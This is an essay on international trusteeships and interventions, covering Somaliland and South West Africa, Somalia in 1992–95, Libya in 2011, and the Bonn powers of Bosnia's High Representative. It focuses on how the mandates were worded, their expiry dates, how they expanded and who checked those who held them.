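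Historians disagree about how well Italy did. In the foreword to Carpanelli and Scovazzi's volume, Abdulqawi Ahmed Yusuf, a Somali jurist who was then president of the International Court of Justice, calls the fascist period perhaps the most oppressive in Somali history. But he thinks the trustee gradually won a large measure of confidence by building a state, working with the nationalist parties and respecting the terms of the trusteeship, including its end date. Tortolini (2020) argues in *The Trust Territory of Somaliland, 1950-1960* that the UN relied on experienced Italian administrators and ignored the complexity of Somali clan structure, and that this caused democratic institutions to fail and allowed colonialism to continue. In another study, Tortolini traces some of the later instability to the differences between Italian and British rule.

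Calling the trusteeship a failure needs some qualification. Somalia held competitive elections in the 1960s, and a president who lost re-election in 1967 left office peacefully. Soldiers seized power in 1969, and the state collapsed in 1991. A longer trusteeship might have produced stronger institutions, but the record does not show that it would have, and the Somalis most involved had asked for a shorter one.

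### South West Africa, 1920–90

South African troops captured South West Africa from Germany in 1915, and South Africa received it as a class C League of Nations mandate in 1920. The territory shares a long border with South Africa, and white South Africans settled in it. The mandate required South Africa to "promote to the utmost" the well-being of the inhabitants, but did not specify how long it would last or how the League could remove South Africa if it broke the terms.

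The League dissolved in 1946. South Africa asked the UN to let it annex South West Africa, and the General Assembly refused. The other mandatories that kept their territories placed them under UN trusteeship, but South Africa would not. According to Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023), its government insisted in 1946 that the mandate had lapsed with the League and that it was not obliged to sign a trusteeship agreement. It soon stopped sending reports. In effect, South Africa was claiming that its duties under the mandate had ended with the League but that it could still govern the territory.

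The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for legal advice. The court's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) rejected South Africa's claim that the mandate had lapsed, because South Africa's authority came from the mandate and would have lapsed with it. All the judges agreed that the territory was still under the mandate. By twelve votes to two, the court found that South Africa still had to report and forward petitions, and that the UN had inherited the League's supervisory role. South Africa could not change the territory's status without the UN's consent. But the judges also held, by eight votes to six, that the Charter did not oblige South Africa to accept trusteeship. The Charter provides that territories "may be placed" under the system, with later agreements to determine which ones and on what terms.

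The opinion meant South Africa could not lawfully annex the territory, but it gave the UN no means of removing South Africa. The opinion was also only advisory, and South Africa ignored it.

In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sought a binding judgment that South Africa had, among other things, broken its duty to the inhabitants by imposing apartheid. They relied on a clause that let a League member take disputes about the mandate to court. In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. In July 1966 it rejected their claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken its duties, ruling that the two countries had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. It reasoned that South Africa owed those duties to the League as an institution, and that individual members could enforce only provisions that concerned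 their own interests, such as the treatment of their missionaries.

The judges had split seven to seven. The president, Percy Spender, who had worried in *Certain Expenses* about unchecked majorities inside the UN, broke the tie with a casting vote. His vote left South Africa without an effective check, because the only body entitled to enforce the most important duties had ceased to exist 20 years earlier.

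The General Assembly responded in October 1966 by declaring, by 114 votes to 2 with three abstentions, that South Africa had broken the mandate and that the mandate was over. In May 1967 it created a council to govern the territory and do all it could to bring about independence by June 1968. South Africa would not let the council in, and the target date passed without effect.

The Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1970 and asked the International Court of Justice what followed from this. The Court's *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971) held, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. The mandate did not mention revocation, but the judges reasoned that one party to an agreement can generally end it if the other commits a serious breach, even if the text does not mention this right. They also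 rejected the idea that the mandatory had to consent to its removal, because a mandatory that had seriously broken its obligations would never consent. Gerald Fitzmaurice dissented, arguing that neither the League nor the UN had ever had the power to revoke the mandate unilaterally.

Under the opinion, other states were not to recognise or support South Africa's administration. Acts such as registering births and marriages were an exception, so that the inhabitants would not suffer. South Africa stayed for almost 19 more years and fought a guerrilla war against the territory's main independence movement. Britain, France and the United States repeatedly vetoed mandatory sanctions over the territory. South Africa agreed to leave in December 1988, as part of a settlement that also removed Cuban troops from Angola. A UN mission supervised elections in 1989, under a plan the Security Council had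 approved in 1978. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

### How much the date explains

The two trustees wanted different things. Italy was recovering from defeat and wanted to be respectable again, and it did not join the UN until 1955. *Reluctant Decolonisation* also describes secret Italian plans to win influence and protect economic interests in Somaliland. But the territory was far away and expensive, and Italy could pursue many of those interests after independence. South Africa had an army just across the border from South West Africa, and settlers and valuable mines inside it. A Black-majority government there would also have threatened South Africa's political system. If South Africa's mandate had had an end date and Italy's had not, Italy would probably still have left in the 1960s and South Africa would probably have stayed beyond its deadline.

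Other trust territories support this reading. The United Nations yearbook for 1959 lists French-administered Togoland and Cameroons, alongside Somaliland, as due for independence in 1960. The two French territories had started without a deadline, and both became independent before Somaliland. In 1954 a UN visiting mission suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, and Britain objected to setting a timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961. By then colonial rule was collapsing across Africa, so Somaliland would almost certainly have become independent at about the same time even without a fixed end date.

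The fixed end date still mattered. Resolution 289 also required Libya to become independent by 1 January 1952, although its British and French administrators had earlier favoured a ten-year trusteeship. Libya became independent eight days before the deadline, though Britain and the United States kept military bases there. In 1949 the wave of African independence had not begun, and Italy's supporters were asking for up to 30 years. A fixed date protected Somalis in case that wave never came. It also meant that officials had to plan for a handover from the start and that nobody had to prove Somalis were ready.

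An expiry clause might have prevented most of the legal argument over South West Africa, which lasted from 1946 to 1971 and concerned whether the mandate survived, who supervised it and who could end it. But the Court's answer in 1971 was about as clear as a date would have been, and South Africa still stayed for nearly two more decades. It left because of the cost of the war, pressure from abroad and a deal on Angola. An end date makes clear when an intervener's authority runs out, but it doesn't remove an intervener that has the strength and a strong reason to stay.

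A fixed end date also doesn't reliably predict how a country will fare after independence. Namibia waited far longer than Somalia, but has held regular elections since independence and has had no military coup. The two countries differ in many other ways, including that Namibia became independent as the Cold War was ending, so the comparison doesn't justify long trusteeships. But it is a reason not to judge a trusteeship only by whether the trustee left on time.

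### Bain's objection and a reply

All of this assumes that a well-run trusteeship that ends on time is acceptable, but the political theorist William Bain thinks it is wrong even then. Lang (2004) reviews his book *Between Anarchy and Society*, which traces trusteeship from British rule in India to the UN's administration of Kosovo and East Timor. Bain is sympathetic to the humanitarian motives behind trusteeship, but the book concludes that it "cannot escape its imperial past", because we owe people respect simply as human beings, whether or not respecting them produces peace or prosperity.

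*In Praise of Folly* (Bain 2006) argues more formally that people should not be subject to coercion unless they have consented to it. The parties to a contract agree on terms as equals, whereas a trustee decides what is good for the beneficiary and can enforce the decision. If the beneficiary is really an equal, the trustee has no right to do this, and the structure of the relationship rules out genuine consent. Bain also objects that supporters of international administration now present rule by foreigners as a way to protect human rights, when people once recognised it as a denial of human dignity.

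On this view, the ten-year limit in Somaliland shortened a wrong but did not justify it. The facts fit this objection fairly well. The largest nationalist party went to New York to reject Italian rule, and the Assembly imposed it anyway, after governments struck a bargain in which Somalis had no vote.

*The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (2010), by the legal scholars Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle, offers the basis of a reply to Bain, though it does not address him directly. A fiduciary holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that every state stands in this position towards the people under its power, who cannot realistically resist it. Human rights are the duties that come with the position. They forbid the state to dominate people or use them as mere instruments, and require it to give everyone equal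 security under the rule of law. If that is correct, a trust-like relationship does not in itself deny anyone's dignity. Governments normally rule without each person's individual agreement, and they should be judged by whether they keep their duties.

The reply works better as a defence of government in general than of government by outsiders. Citizens of an ordinary state can usually hope to influence or replace their rulers, but Somalis could not vote out Italy. Even so, Bain's principle seems too strict where the realistic alternative is war or rule by a local militia, which the inhabitants haven't consented to either. *Paternalism and Global Governance* (Barnett, 2015) describes care and control as entangled in much of what international bodies do, and it is hard to see how anyone could stop a massacre without some control.

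The two positions are closest on who decides when the trustee leaves. Somalis had no say in the original date, but by 1959 they had an elected assembly, which asked for an earlier one, and Italy and the UN agreed within four months. The people of South West Africa could only send petitions, and from 1946 their trustee denied that the UN had any right to supervise it.

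## Somalia 1992–95 and Libya 2011: from protecting civilians to fighting one side

Outsiders returned to Somalia in 1992, a year after its state collapsed, to stop a famine. In 2011 Western and Arab governments sent aircraft to Libya to stop an army from attacking a rebel city. Both interventions began by protecting civilians and within months became wars against one party. The Security Council authorized the wider job in Somalia in writing, whereas in Libya the intervening governments widened the job themselves by interpreting an unchanged mandate broadly.

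### Guarding the food

By the middle of 1992, drought and clan warfare had put about 1.5 million Somalis at risk of starvation, according to the UN's envoy. Foreign food was arriving, but armed gangs stole much of it. The UN's first mission, UNOSOM I (the United Nations Operation in Somalia), had 500 Pakistani soldiers to guard the supplies. Militias in Mogadishu, the capital, had more firepower, and the soldiers stayed at the airport. In November a new envoy reported that perhaps only a fifth of the aid was reaching the people who needed it. That month President George H. W. Bush offered American troops.

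The Security Council accepted the offer on 3 December in resolution 794 (1992). It authorised the American-led force to use "all necessary means" to create "a secure environment for humanitarian relief operations". It set no date for the force to leave, but asked for reports that would allow a "prompt transition" to UN peacekeepers. The force, called the Unified Task Force (UNITAF), deployed about 37,000 troops across about 40 per cent of the country.

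The phrase "secure environment" could have covered a much bigger job. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, wanted UNITAF to disarm the factions throughout Somalia before it left. This was a reasonable reading, since the preamble to resolution 794 also expressed the Council's determination to restore "peace, stability and law and order". The American commanders rejected this reading. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole 2005), an official history for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how they kept the job small. On 2 December General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent a planning order that included disarming any forces that interfered with relief. General Joseph Hoar, the regional commander, protested, and an amendment removed the task four days later. UNITAF made the militias keep their heavy weapons in agreed storage areas but mostly left small arms alone,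 and it stayed out of northern Somalia, where the Americans saw no humanitarian need.

The officers were cautious partly because they remembered Vietnam, where the military commitment had grown while the political goals stayed vague. Since August they had been asking civilian officials to define an end state. Somali clans felt safe only if they were heavily armed, so disarming them would probably have meant fighting them. Robert Johnston, UNITAF's commander, worried that house-to-house searches could keep his troops there indefinitely. The operation also cost $692 million, and Bush's national security adviser had wanted the troops home by 20 January, when Bush left office, though Powell and the defence secretary told him this was impossible.

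UNITAF's mission therefore stayed narrow mainly because the United States wanted to leave. American orders set its limits, and a more ambitious government could have used the same resolution to justify a larger operation.

By the spring of 1993 the relief effort had almost ended starvation, and Mogadishu was quiet. But in March, according to the UN's history of the mission, Somalia still had no functioning government, organised police or disciplined army, and no foreign troops had deployed in the north-east, the north-west or along the Kenyan border. The militias kept their small arms. In February one of them had driven its rivals, who were allies of General Mohamed Farah Aidid, out of the port of Kismayo, although American and Belgian troops were in the city. Aidid was one of the two main warlords in Mogadishu. He had quietly moved his own armed trucks out of the capital when he was supposed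 to put them in storage.

In November 1992, before the troops landed, American military planners told a White House committee that it could not separate relief from politics, because soldiers who protected food in the interior would have to challenge the warlords there. Powell responded by keeping UNITAF's job small while seeking a very broad mandate for the UN mission that would follow, including political reconciliation, a new police force and nation-building. UNITAF's mandate could be narrow partly because the UN mission was due to take on everything UNITAF left undone.

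### Resolution 814 and the hunt for Aidid

The Security Council granted the broad mandate in resolution 814 (1993), adopted on 26 March. It asked the UN to help rebuild Somalia's political institutions, economy and police, and stressed the "crucial importance" of disarmament. The new mission, UNOSOM II, was to maintain a secure environment "throughout Somalia", with enforcement powers under Chapter VII. The mandate would expire on 31 October unless the Council renewed it. According to Poole, American officials had drafted the resolution without appreciating how hard its aims would be to achieve or how deeply they would involve the United States.

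UNOSOM II had a much larger job than UNITAF and far fewer resources. The plan called for 28,000 troops, but about 18,000 were in place in early June. When the mission took over on 4 May, its military headquarters had only 22 per cent of its authorised staff. The Clinton administration wanted the UN to succeed without a prominent American role, so it contributed supply troops and a quick reaction force that stayed under American command.

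The fighting began over disarmament. On 5 June Pakistani troops inspected five sites where the UN allowed Aidid's militia to store weapons. One site also housed his radio station, which he apparently feared the troops would seize. His militiamen ambushed a returning Pakistani convoy, while others attacked elsewhere in the city. They killed 24 Pakistanis by Poole's count, or 25 by the UN's.

The next day, the Security Council passed resolution 837 (1993), which gave the mission a new task while presenting it as one the mission already had. It "reaffirms" that resolution 814 already authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including their arrest, trial and punishment. Resolution 814 had mentioned holding people accountable for breaches of humanitarian law and helping the Somali police to investigate them, but the Council had not used it to order the UN's own troops to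 hunt anybody.

It also acted in a great hurry. Neither Powell nor his deputy could later remember seeing the final text. The text did not name Aidid, as Powell had asked. But on 17 June Jonathan Howe, the retired American admiral who led the UN mission, ordered Aidid's arrest, and the mission later offered a $25,000 reward. The resolution was about whoever was responsible, but the mission was now campaigning against one man and, in practice, against his militia and much of his sub-clan.

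The campaign made Aidid stronger. On 12 July American forces attacked one of his command centres without the usual warning and killed elders of his sub-clan. Other sub-clans then began to support him. The Moroccans and Pakistanis had stopped taking part in offensives after the fighting in June, and France had moved its troops out of Mogadishu, so the Americans did more of the fighting. Powell opposed sending special forces to capture Aidid until August, when mines killed four American soldiers and wounded others. He then told the defence secretary that they had to act "or we are going to be nibbled to death". Poole notes that Powell changed his mind because of the ambushes, without any broader review of the policy.

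In late September officials in Washington said publicly that they now wanted to isolate Aidid politically rather than capture him, but commanders in Mogadishu received no new orders. On 3 October American special forces raided a building near the Olympic Hotel and captured 24 of Aidid's men, but his militia shot down two helicopters and surrounded many of the troops. The battle lasted until the next morning and killed 18 Americans. The Somalis reported 312 dead. On 7 October President Clinton announced that American combat troops would leave by 31 March 1994. The following spring, governments were much less willing to act in Rwanda because of what had happened in Mogadishu.

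The war on Aidid ended as abruptly as it had started. In November the Council set up an inquiry into the June attack, and the mission suspended its arrests. On 2 December a US Army plane flew Aidid to peace talks in Ethiopia because he refused to board a UN aircraft.

In February 1994 the Council cut the mandate back to one that relied on voluntary disarmament. The Secretary-General would have preferred to keep the power to disarm militias by force, but he had written to 42 governments for troops and other help, and by January he had received no offers of troops. The Council renewed the mandate six times, once for only four days. The last extension ran to 31 March 1995, and the remaining UN troops left early that month. The expiry clause gave the Council regular chances to reconsider, but the mission shrank mainly because governments would no longer supply it.

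The UN estimates that the whole effort saved at least a quarter of a million lives. It also helped revive a police force of about 8,000, but it left no national government. Critics later argued that UNITAF should have disarmed Mogadishu in December 1992, when the warlords were still in awe of American power. The officers in charge thought disarming a whole city was impossible. Nobody tested either view, and UNOSOM II's failure with a weaker force doesn't show what a stronger one could have done six months earlier.

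### The phrase "mission creep"

Somalia popularised the phrase "mission creep". The columnist Jim Hoagland used it in *The Washington Post* in April 1993, and in July he warned of mission creep in Somalia itself. By September, Ambassador Robert Gosende, the senior American diplomat in Mogadishu, had asked for more troops to sweep the city, and General Hoar had written to General Powell warning of "additional mission creep". A year later the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994) discussed whether the same thing was happening to American troops in Haiti, and defined mission creep as an "unconscious expansion" of their basic role.

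The expansion of the mandate in Somalia was only partly "unconscious." Governments negotiated the largest expansion, resolution 814, for months, and the Council adopted it openly. Arguing against Hoar, Gosende recalled that American officials had coordinated "every phrase, period and comma" of the resolution. He added that Hoar's staff had been happy to hand political reconciliation and the police over to the UN. Poole also observes that what counted as mission creep depended on who was defining the mission at the time.

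The word fits the summer of 1993 better. A committee of deputies in Washington made a series of small decisions, usually in response to the latest attack, and rarely reconsidered the operation's purpose. The Joint Staff kept a chart of humanitarian, security and political goals, with estimated dates, to show how each depended on the others. The chart showed that the political work was falling behind, but nobody had a way to get the UN or the United States to act on it.

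### Resolution 1973 and the argument from Gaddafi's rule

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969. By mid-March his army had retaken several rebel towns and was approaching Benghazi, the centre of the revolt. He promised to show "no mercy" to those who resisted, but offered amnesty to rebels who put down their weapons. The Arab League asked the Security Council for a no-fly zone.

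The Council adopted resolution 1973 on 17 March by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", and excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form". It also set up the no-fly zone and demanded a ceasefire. It did not mention removing Gaddafi, and it had no expiry clause.

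French, British and American strikes began on 19 March and quickly stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month. Its task then grew through a chain of arguments, each of which was plausible:

- The mandate covered civilians under threat, so NATO did not have to wait for an attack before it struck.
- Gaddafi's forces were shelling other places, such as the besieged city of Misrata, so the danger did not end at Benghazi.
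- The forces in the field depended on headquarters, communications and supplies, so these were legitimate targets too.
- Gaddafi could order new attacks whenever the bombing stopped, so civilians would remain under threat for as long as he ruled.

In April 2011 Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France, accepted in a joint newspaper article that their mandate did not include removing Gaddafi by force. But they wrote that it was "impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power", and that NATO should continue its operations while he remained. That made his departure a condition for ending the operation without making it an official aim. Their reasoning resembles the implied-powers reasoning that the World Court had accepted for the UN, except that the governments using the power also decided how much of it they needed.

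Governments also interpreted other parts of the text flexibly. Britain, France and Qatar put small teams on the ground to help the rebels, reasoning that these were not an occupation force. France dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains despite an arms embargo, relying on a clause that allowed protective measures "notwithstanding" part of the embargo.

NATO also protected civilians unevenly. When rebels besieged Gaddafi's home town of Sirte that autumn, civilians there were in danger, but NATO kept striking the government's side. Militias from Misrata drove out the entire population of Tawergha, a town they accused of supporting Gaddafi. Protecting all civilians would have required NATO to restrain its own allies, which it was reluctant to do.

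Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him. A week later the Council voted to end the authorisation on 31 October. Until then critics of the campaign had no way of stopping it, because the United States, Britain and France could each veto a resolution to end the authorisation. A three-month expiry clause would have changed the bargaining, because the campaign's supporters would have needed a new vote to continue. But Gaddafi would also have known how long he needed to hold out.

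### Drift or a lawful reading?

In September 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons reported that by the summer of 2011 the limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change". The committee thought that the coalition had secured Benghazi in less than 24 hours and could then have tried diplomacy. It also concluded that the British government had overstated the original threat, because the available evidence did not show that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre there.

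The British government rejected these conclusions. It said that Gaddafi had been unpredictable, that he had the means and motive to carry out his threats, and that the coalition had stayed within the UN mandate throughout. Cameron had told Parliament in March 2011 that the resolution gave no legal authority to remove Gaddafi by military means, so the government's defence was that he fell as a result of the effort to protect civilians, and that the strikes were not intended to remove him.

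The committee's finding about Benghazi is weaker, because it had five years of hindsight and the governments had only a few days. Gaddafi had threatened the city and had an army outside it, so there was good reason to take him seriously. The finding that the mission drifted from protecting civilians to changing the regime is harder to dispute. Lord Richards, a former head of Britain's armed forces, told the committee that the two aims had been hard to keep apart, and that "one thing morphed almost ineluctably into the other".

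"Drift" may be too kind a word, because the leading interveners wanted Gaddafi gone before the Security Council voted, and their mandate did not mention removing him. Obama called on him to leave on 3 March, and France recognised the rebels' council as Libya's government a week later. They may have sincerely believed that civilians would never be safe under Gaddafi, but the belief was also convenient, and nobody outside the coalition had the authority to test it. In April, Gaddafi accepted an African Union plan for a ceasefire and talks. The rebels rejected it because it did not require him to go, and the coalition put little pressure on them to reconsider. The plan might well have failed, since Gaddafi had broken his word on ceasefires before.

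### Responsibility while protecting

Brazil, which had abstained on resolution 1973, sent the UN a paper in November 2011 proposing a principle of "responsibility while protecting". The name was adapted from the "responsibility to protect", a commitment UN members made in 2005. Under that commitment, each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and the Security Council may act if a state manifestly fails to do so. Brazil accepted the commitment but pointed to a growing perception that governments could misuse it to change regimes.

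In the paper, Brazil argued that governments should exhaust peaceful means before using force, and that the Council should limit the legal terms, operations and duration of any authorisation. Brazil wanted interveners to respect both the letter and the spirit of the mandate, and to use proportionate force that never caused more harm than the Council had authorised it to prevent. It also wanted the Council to have better procedures for monitoring how governments interpreted and carried out its resolutions.

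Western governments received the proposal coolly. They objected most to requiring prevention, peaceful measures and force to follow in a strict order, because a massacre may not leave time for every earlier step. Some also feared that the Council would try to manage military operations by committee. Brazil softened the requirement for a strict order in 2012, but it soon stopped promoting the idea and the Council never adopted it. The proposal for monitoring deserved more attention than it got. It would not have changed who decided to use force, but it would have required the interveners to explain to the principal, during the campaign, how each new target protected civilians.

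The effect on Syria came sooner. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the Syrian government's attacks on protesters and hinted at later sanctions. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Russia and China vetoed two more drafts in 2012. None of the three drafts authorised military action, and Russia had an ally, arms sales and a naval base to protect in Syria, so it might well have vetoed them even without the intervention in Libya. South Africa's abstention in October is better evidence of Libya's effect, because South Africa had voted for resolution 1973 and had no comparable stake in Syria. Its ambassador complained that governments had gone far beyond the intent of recent Council resolutions.

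After Libya, the Council continued to authorise peacekeepers to protect civilians by force in countries such as Mali and the Central African Republic, where the host governments agreed. The harder case is a government that is attacking its own people, because the states that abstained in 2011 had learnt that authorising force to protect civilians might lead to regime change.

### Too much, or not long enough

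Libya held an election in 2012, but its new authorities never gained control of the militias that had beaten Gaddafi. By 2014 the country had rival governments and a second civil war. Critics of the outcome disagree about which mistake caused it.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the mistake was intervening on the rebels' side at all. In his account, Gaddafi's army was close to winning in March 2011, when about 1,000 people had died. He estimates that NATO's support then made the war roughly six times as long and increased the number of deaths at least sevenfold. These estimates hold only if, without NATO, the war would have ended soon after Benghazi fell, with few reprisals. That is possible, but Gaddafi's record gives little reason to expect restraint, and an insurgency might have continued elsewhere.

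In 2016 Obama called the failure to plan for the aftermath probably the worst mistake of his presidency, though he still thought intervening had been right. NATO left 11 days after Gaddafi's death, although the head of Libya's interim government had asked it to stay until the end of the year. The UN had only a small political mission in the country. The House of Commons committee accepted part of both arguments, criticising the turn to regime change and the lack of any strategy for Libya afterwards.

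Staying longer would have been difficult. The Libyans who wanted continued air cover did not want foreign troops on the ground, and resolution 1973 had ruled out an occupation. Somalia also gives some reason to doubt that a larger mission would have succeeded. UNOSOM II had a broad mandate to disarm militias and rebuild a state, and its attempt to do so started a war. But UNOSOM II was badly understaffed, and Somalia's government had collapsed before it arrived. In Libya the interveners helped to destroy the government themselves, so they could hardly claim that what replaced it was not their responsibility.

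## Bosnia since 1995: an overseer that interprets its own powers

The governments that intervened in Libya interpreted their own mandate without being given the authority to do so. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the peace agreement gave the intervener that authority. The agreement ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995, and it created a civilian official, the High Representative, to coordinate the peace. Two years later the High Representative began imposing laws and dismissing elected politicians. His office was supposed to close in 2007, but it was still open in December 2026.

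### A coordinator with the last word

The parties negotiated the agreement at an American air base in Dayton, Ohio. It kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two largely self-governing parts, called entities. Most people in the Federation are Bosniaks (who are mostly Muslim) or Croats, and most people in Republika Srpska are Serbs. The central government is weak, and each of the three groups can block many of its decisions. A NATO-led force took charge of the military side of the agreement.

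Under Annex 10, which covered civilian matters, the High Representative was to monitor how the parties carried out the agreement, coordinate the many civilian agencies in the country, and "facilitate" the resolution of difficulties. He had no authority over the troops. The first High Representative, the Swedish politician Carl Bildt, had to rely mostly on persuasion, and the nationalist parties that had fought the war often ignored him.

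But Article V made him "the final authority in theater" on how to interpret the annex. The drafters may only have wanted someone on the spot to settle disagreements quickly, but they provided no way to appeal his interpretations.

It was also unclear whom the High Representative answered to. The parties to the agreement had requested a High Representative, and the UN Security Council endorsed the post. In practice the High Representative takes political guidance from the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations formed in December 1995 to support the agreement. Its Steering Board, which includes the United States and the main European powers, chooses who holds the post. Neither Annex 10 nor the Steering Board set an expiry date for the post.

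### From Annex 10 to the Bonn powers

The office acquired its main powers without any amendment to the Dayton agreement, in four steps:

1. Annex 10 let the High Representative facilitate the solution of difficulties "as the High Representative judges necessary". This left him to decide how much facilitating a problem needed.
2. In May 1997 the Steering Board met in Sintra, Portugal, and allowed him to suspend media that seriously undermined the agreement. That October, NATO-led troops seized Bosnian Serb television transmitters at his request.
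3. In December 1997 the full Peace Implementation Council met in Bonn. It welcomed the "intention" of the second High Representative, the Spanish diplomat Carlos Westendorp, to use his final authority over interpretation to make binding decisions. These could include interim measures when the parties failed to agree, action against officials who broke their commitments, and "other measures" to carry out the agreement.
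4. The Security Council expressed support for the Bonn conclusions within days. In 1998 it affirmed in a Chapter VII resolution that he could make binding decisions as he judged necessary on the issues discussed at Bonn.

The argument combines two clauses. If an official may facilitate solutions and has the final say on what "facilitate" means, he can conclude that it includes giving orders. This reading is strained, because the authority to interpret a text is normally the authority to settle disputes about its meaning, not to add to it. Westendorp seems to have understood what he was doing. Shortly before the Bonn meeting, he told a Bosnian magazine that nobody hands you power, you simply seize it, and no one will object if you use it well.

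The Bonn powers still have a respectable legal defence. The governments overseeing the peace, meeting as the Peace Implementation Council, approved Westendorp's new reading of his powers before he used it, and the Security Council approved it soon afterwards. The International Court of Justice had relied on similar approval in *Certain Expenses*. Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) therefore describes the Peace Implementation Council as having granted the powers. But the Council's conclusions merely welcomed what Westendorp already intended to do, so he proposed the expansion of his own mandate and the Council agreed to it.

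### How often the office used them

Westendorp imposed a citizenship law within a week of the Bonn meeting. He followed it with a flag, a design for the banknotes and common car number plates. The plates mattered because the old ones had revealed which side a driver came from, making it dangerous to cross between the entities. In March 1999 he dismissed Nikola Poplašen, the elected president of Republika Srpska.

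The office publishes its decisions. Counts differ slightly, so these are rounded to the nearest five:

| Year | Binding decisions |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 30 |
| 1999 | 90 |
| 2000 | 85 |
| 2001 | 55 |
| 2002 | 155 |
| 2003 | 95 |
| 2004 | 160 |
| 2005 | 90 |

The totals combine measures as different as laws, dismissals, appointments and technical corrections, but use of the powers clearly rose as the war receded. The High Representative who used them most was Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, with about 430 uses between 2002 and 2006, according to *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt* (Ilanković, 2026). Ashdown said on taking office that he would do what he thought was right for the country as a whole rather than look for the midpoint between the three groups, which is roughly how an elected prime minister might describe the job.

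The largest set of dismissals came on 30 June 2004. The UN's war crimes tribunal in The Hague had charged Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, with genocide, but Republika Srpska had not arrested him or any other suspect in the nine years since the war. Because of this, NATO refused at a summit that week to admit Bosnia to its partnership programme. Ashdown then dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials, including the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament and its interior minister, and barred them from public and party office. He dismissed nine more in December.

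None of them had a hearing before an independent judge, and none could appeal to a court. Ashdown blamed many of them for belonging to a political system that protected fugitives, without proving that each person had helped one.

The pressure probably worked to some extent. In 2005 the authorities in Republika Srpska began to help transfer suspects to The Hague. But they were also under pressure from NATO and the European Union, which had made cooperation a condition of closer ties. Karadžić was living in Serbia, where the police arrested him in 2008.

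After Ashdown left in 2006, the powers gradually fell out of use. Valentin Inzko, an Austrian diplomat who held the post from 2009 to 2021, imposed almost nothing for most of the 2010s. Then, in his last days in office, he outlawed denying genocide, including the genocide at Srebrenica.

### The "European Raj"

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin of the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, published the best-known attack on the system in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2003. They called it a "European Raj", comparing Bosnia to British India in the early nineteenth century, when liberal reformers thought that enlightened officials should govern India for its own good.

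Knaus and Martin mainly criticized how the purpose of the powers had changed. Westendorp had asked for them so he could deal with people who were wrecking the peace. By 2003 renewed war was unlikely, but the office was using the same powers to write ordinary legislation on subjects such as courts and the economy. Knaus and Martin argued that emergency powers had become a routine way to govern. Since the High Representative could interpret his own mandate, his powers were essentially unlimited, and Bosnians could neither vote him out nor challenge him in court.

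Knaus and Martin also thought the system damaged the politics it was meant to improve. A Bosnian politician had no reason to make an unpopular compromise if a foreigner would impose it anyway. Citizens who wanted a better law had more reason to lobby the foreigner than their parliament. Knaus and Martin wanted the office to give up its powers quickly and let Bosnian institutions make decisions themselves, even if they made mistakes.

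The office's defenders replied that it had faced deliberate obstruction. They argued that nationalist leaders, who had gained from ethnic division during the war, would have blocked the common institutions indefinitely. The best evidence for this view is the return of property. When people fled, local authorities gave their homes to members of the authorities' own ethnic group, and had little wish to return them. In 1999 the third High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, imposed laws that let the owners reclaim their homes, and dismissed officials who blocked them. Owners eventually recovered about 200,000 homes. The parties responsible for the expulsions are very unlikely to have agreed to this by themselves in the same period.

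The property laws are a strong argument that the High Representative needed the powers in 1999, but they don't justify the much wider use that Knaus and Martin criticised in 2003. Obstruction also became harder to identify over time. In a country with three groups and many vetoes, rejecting a reform can be either sabotage or ordinary opposition, and the High Representative decided which it was.

### The fight over a right of appeal

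The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, examined the overseer's powers in March 2005. It accepted that Bosnia had needed them just after the war, but considered the power to impose laws incompatible in the long run with democracy and sovereignty. It wrote that the longer the arrangement lasted, "the more questionable it becomes".

The commission was more worried about the dismissals. It thought that a dismissal should follow a fair hearing, rest on sufficient proof and be open to appeal. It also thought that the High Representative was pursuing a political agenda and was not an independent judge. It recommended phasing out the powers and having a panel of independent lawyers review his decisions until they were gone. The office did not set up such a panel.

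Bosnia's Constitutional Court had already established a partial check on the High Representative's power. In 2000 it decided that when he imposed a law, he was acting in place of the Bosnian parliament, so the court could review the law's content like that of any other. It would not consider whether he had the power to impose it. Dismissals were orders about individuals rather than laws, and no domestic body could review them.

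Two of the men Ashdown dismissed in 2004 took their cases to the court. In July 2006 it ruled that Bosnia had violated their right to an effective remedy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges held that the state had a duty to raise the lack of an appeal with the Peace Implementation Council and the Security Council, but they did not reinstate the men.

Ashdown's successor, the German politician Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded in March 2007 with an order on how to "implement" the ruling. It treated any attempt to create a domestic procedure for reviewing his decisions as an attempt to undermine the peace agreement. It also required Bosnian courts to reject any challenge to those decisions unless he had consented in advance. He had used his powers sparingly until then, and thought the international bodies had to provide the remedy. But they provided none, and his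 order had blocked the review the court wanted.

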